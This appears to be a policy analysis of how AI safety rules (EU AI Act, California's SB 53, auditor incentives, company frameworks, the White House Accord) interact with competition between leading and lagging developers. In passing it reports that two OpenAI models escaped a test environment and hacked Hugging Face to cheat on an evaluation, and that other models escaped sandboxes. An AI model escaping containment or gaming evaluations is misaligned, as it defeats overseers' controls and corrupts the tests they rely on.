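Detecting violations takes staff, and the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 165 models exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, as forecast, and the unit does not grow, each person would have to cover four or five models. However, the Commission can fine a company for refusing to provide information or access to a model, so it does not always have to prove the underlying violation first.

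SB 53 relies more on insiders. It bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections may work better at a company with hundreds of safety staff than at a laggard with only a few.

California's law also fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. This makes voluntary promises binding, but companies promise different things. Cedar, the most careful of the three imaginary AI firms, could be fined for skipping a test that a rival never promised to run. A company can reduce this risk by promising less or by wording its promises vaguely.

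OpenAI has already faced two such accusations from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Fortune (2026) reported the first. The group said that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the second accusation, made in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. Both are allegations, not court findings. They also illustrate how closely outsiders examine a leader's releases, which may make a leader's violations more likely to be detected than an obscure laggard's.

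Some dangerous conduct falls outside the law. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request fits self-interest as well as concern about the risk, since a company that now has to take more precautions anyway has a reason to want its rivals to take them too.

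### Auditors who respond to incentives

The chance of detection, which the compliance condition treats as fixed, depends in practice on how hard people decide to look. *Both eyes open* adds this choice to the model of safe and unsafe developers, with 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. A high-quality auditor can detect unsafe development but loses 1 unit of money on each audit. A low-quality auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has before deciding whether to take precautions, and an auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

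The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. A flat payment to all of them doesn't change their incentives, since bad auditors still save the cost of doing the work. The government could instead pay for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Suppose the payment is 2 and a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies. The table gives this auditor's average profit per audit.

| Share of companies that are unsafe | Good auditor's profit |
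|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 |
| 50% | −0.4 |
| 0% | −1 |

Good auditors make money only while nearly all companies are cheating. Once companies respond to good audits by taking precautions, the auditors have nobody to catch and stop investing. Companies notice and return to unsafe development.

*Both eyes open* recommends paying auditors by default and withholding the money only when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a good auditor whose client takes precautions nets 1. A bad auditor with an unsafe client gets 2 if nobody discovers its failure and nothing if the government does. Good work therefore pays better only if the government discovers more than half of such failures. The scheme still needs a capable regulator, but one that checks auditors instead of every company.

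When nobody knows the risk, private auditors in the model balance preventing disasters against avoiding over-regulation better than direct government regulation does. The benefits are weaker when the market has only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number at the frontier. The companies in the model also all start from the same position. If there were a leader and a laggard, the leader would care most about the quality of the laggard's auditor, because it can comply without risking its lead only if someone would catch a rival that cheats.

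Regulators may also prefer to do little. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust AI, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to pay for enforcement. In the model, if regulators aren't rewarded for enforcing the rules, they avoid the expense, developers neglect safety and users stop trusting AI. Outcomes improved when governments rewarded regulators that did a good job, or when users trusted AI only where regulators were effective. The second solution works only if enforcement costs little enough, and it requires ordinary users to know how good their regulator is.

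### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, offers some evidence on which companies agree to rules. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way, and a company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

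The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full by September 2026. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month.

| Company | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | In full | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | In full | Not a signatory |
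| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not listed | Not a signatory |
| Nvidia, the chip maker | Not listed | Signed |

The three companies with the strongest models signed the whole code, but Meta, whose models were well behind theirs in 2025, did not. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). xAI criticized the parts it did not sign for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also reported that the first list of signatories included no companies based in China.

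Laggards were among both the most and the least willing to sign. Some held back while leaders signed, which would fit the compliance condition if the leaders had time to spare. But many companies far behind the frontier also signed, including Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Signing committed them to less, because the safety chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models.

The comparison also covers only the five American companies that were building frontier models and were in the public dispute: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. If two of them had held back for reasons unrelated to the race, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that neither was among the three leaders. Only Meta refused on safety, and a randomly chosen company would have been outside the top three 40% of the time. Meta also differed from the others in that it gave away the weights of its main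 models and had long criticised the Commission's work on AI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also make its own precautions depend on what its competitors do. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes some of its precautions depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

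Such a relaxation clause could in principle discourage a laggard from cheating. With a three-month lead and a four-month delay, the laggard wins only if the leader continues to comply. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it can release its model at once and still finish first, so the laggard gains nothing by cheating. OpenAI's clause takes effect only after the rival's release, so it limits how much OpenAI loses but doesn't deter a laggard.

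Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause that triggered sooner, when a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. An early trigger protects the lead better but makes mistakes more likely. A leader that relies on rumours may drop its precautions because of a rival that was complying all along.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready. Under its new policy, the company promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

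The change writes the compliance condition into Anthropic's own policy, so that the company will wait when it thinks it is far enough ahead. This is more credible than a promise to wait whatever its position, but it is least likely to apply when the race is close. Two companies that are nearly level may each decide that they are not ahead, and then neither would delay. Anthropic also judges its own position, and if it decides that it is behind, it is freed from an expensive duty.

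SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can lawfully relax the framework before changing its conduct, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The White House Accord and safety ratings

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of control at companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

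The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but described it as only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

Meta refused the European code but signed the accord, which has similar aims but no fines. This suggests that signing the accord is weak evidence of willingness to comply, because an agreement without a penalty or a fixed delay is easy to sign from any position in a race. Companies also had a political reason to attend, since the president had invited them and several had recently reported that their models had got into other organisations' systems or escaped test environments.

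Independent ratings are based on what companies do rather than what they have signed. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, which included xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received a D or slightly lower. In the separate study of promises to the White House, OpenAI scored highest of 16 companies, at 83%, and the average was about 50%.

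The three leaders hold the top three places in the Safety Index, which would happen only once in 56 times if the order were random. But the ranking is not enough to tell whether being ahead makes a company careful. Leaders also have more money and staff for safety research, and raters depend heavily on what companies publish, so Chinese companies, which work under different disclosure rules, may look worse than they are. Eight companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

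Highly rated companies can also have serious lapses. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was among the leaders at the time, but that evidently did not ensure that it used its lead for safety.

### Rivals outside the jurisdiction

A foreign laggard may face no penalty for ignoring the rule. Its expected penalty in the compliance condition is then zero, and it wins whenever the rule delays the domestic leader by more than the leader's head start. Opponents of regulation conclude more broadly that almost any rule risks letting a rival win. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on American state AI laws warned Congress that the United States would lose to China without it, but the ban failed.

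Abiri replies that the argument needs three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that the extra speed brings a net gain in security.

Abiri's evidence that leads are short suggests that a country loses little by complying, since rivals will soon catch up anyway. This argument fails if a lead of a few months is enough to gain a lasting advantage, for example because the leader's AI speeds up its own development so much that rivals never catch up.

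On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is a reason to doubt that every rule is a heavy burden, but it has little bearing on a compulsory delay, which slows companies by design, however clearly legislators write it.

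Abiri's third objection is that deregulation weakens the country that tries it. Companies that race without safeguards may give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually release systems that nobody can control. Governments then have to weigh the danger from their own companies against the danger of a foreign country winning the race. The balance depends on how likely each danger is, and on how much a particular rule reduces the first and increases the second.

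### Rules tied to market access

A country can also regulate foreign companies that supply its market. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and even if the model is free. A Chinese laggard that offers a model in the EU therefore has the same duties as an American leader whose model is in the same regulatory category.

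Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which can cost the provider much more than a fine. A year without access to the EU market would cost a company that earns a fifth of its revenue there almost seven times the maximum fine, but it would cost a rival with no European customers nothing.

Companies sometimes threaten to leave rather than comply. Abiri cites a 2023 report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not live with the new rules. In 2025, OpenAI signed the code in full. The threat was a poor guide to what OpenAI did, but the rules changed in the meantime, and one case cannot show how other companies would behave.

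The threat of losing access to the European market puts less pressure on developers of free models, because they may earn little revenue there. A recall also cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. A fine of up to €15 million could still matter to a small developer, but only if the Commission can collect it abroad.

Foreign companies can also launch elsewhere first, as stent makers once did in Europe while they ran trials for the American regulator. If a safety review delays only the European launch, the leader and the laggard both lose months of European sales, but neither has to stop developing its next model. A rule tied to market access therefore protects domestic companies from unregulated competition at home, but it slows a foreign rival's research only if the market is valuable enough for the rival to accept conditions on how it develops its models.
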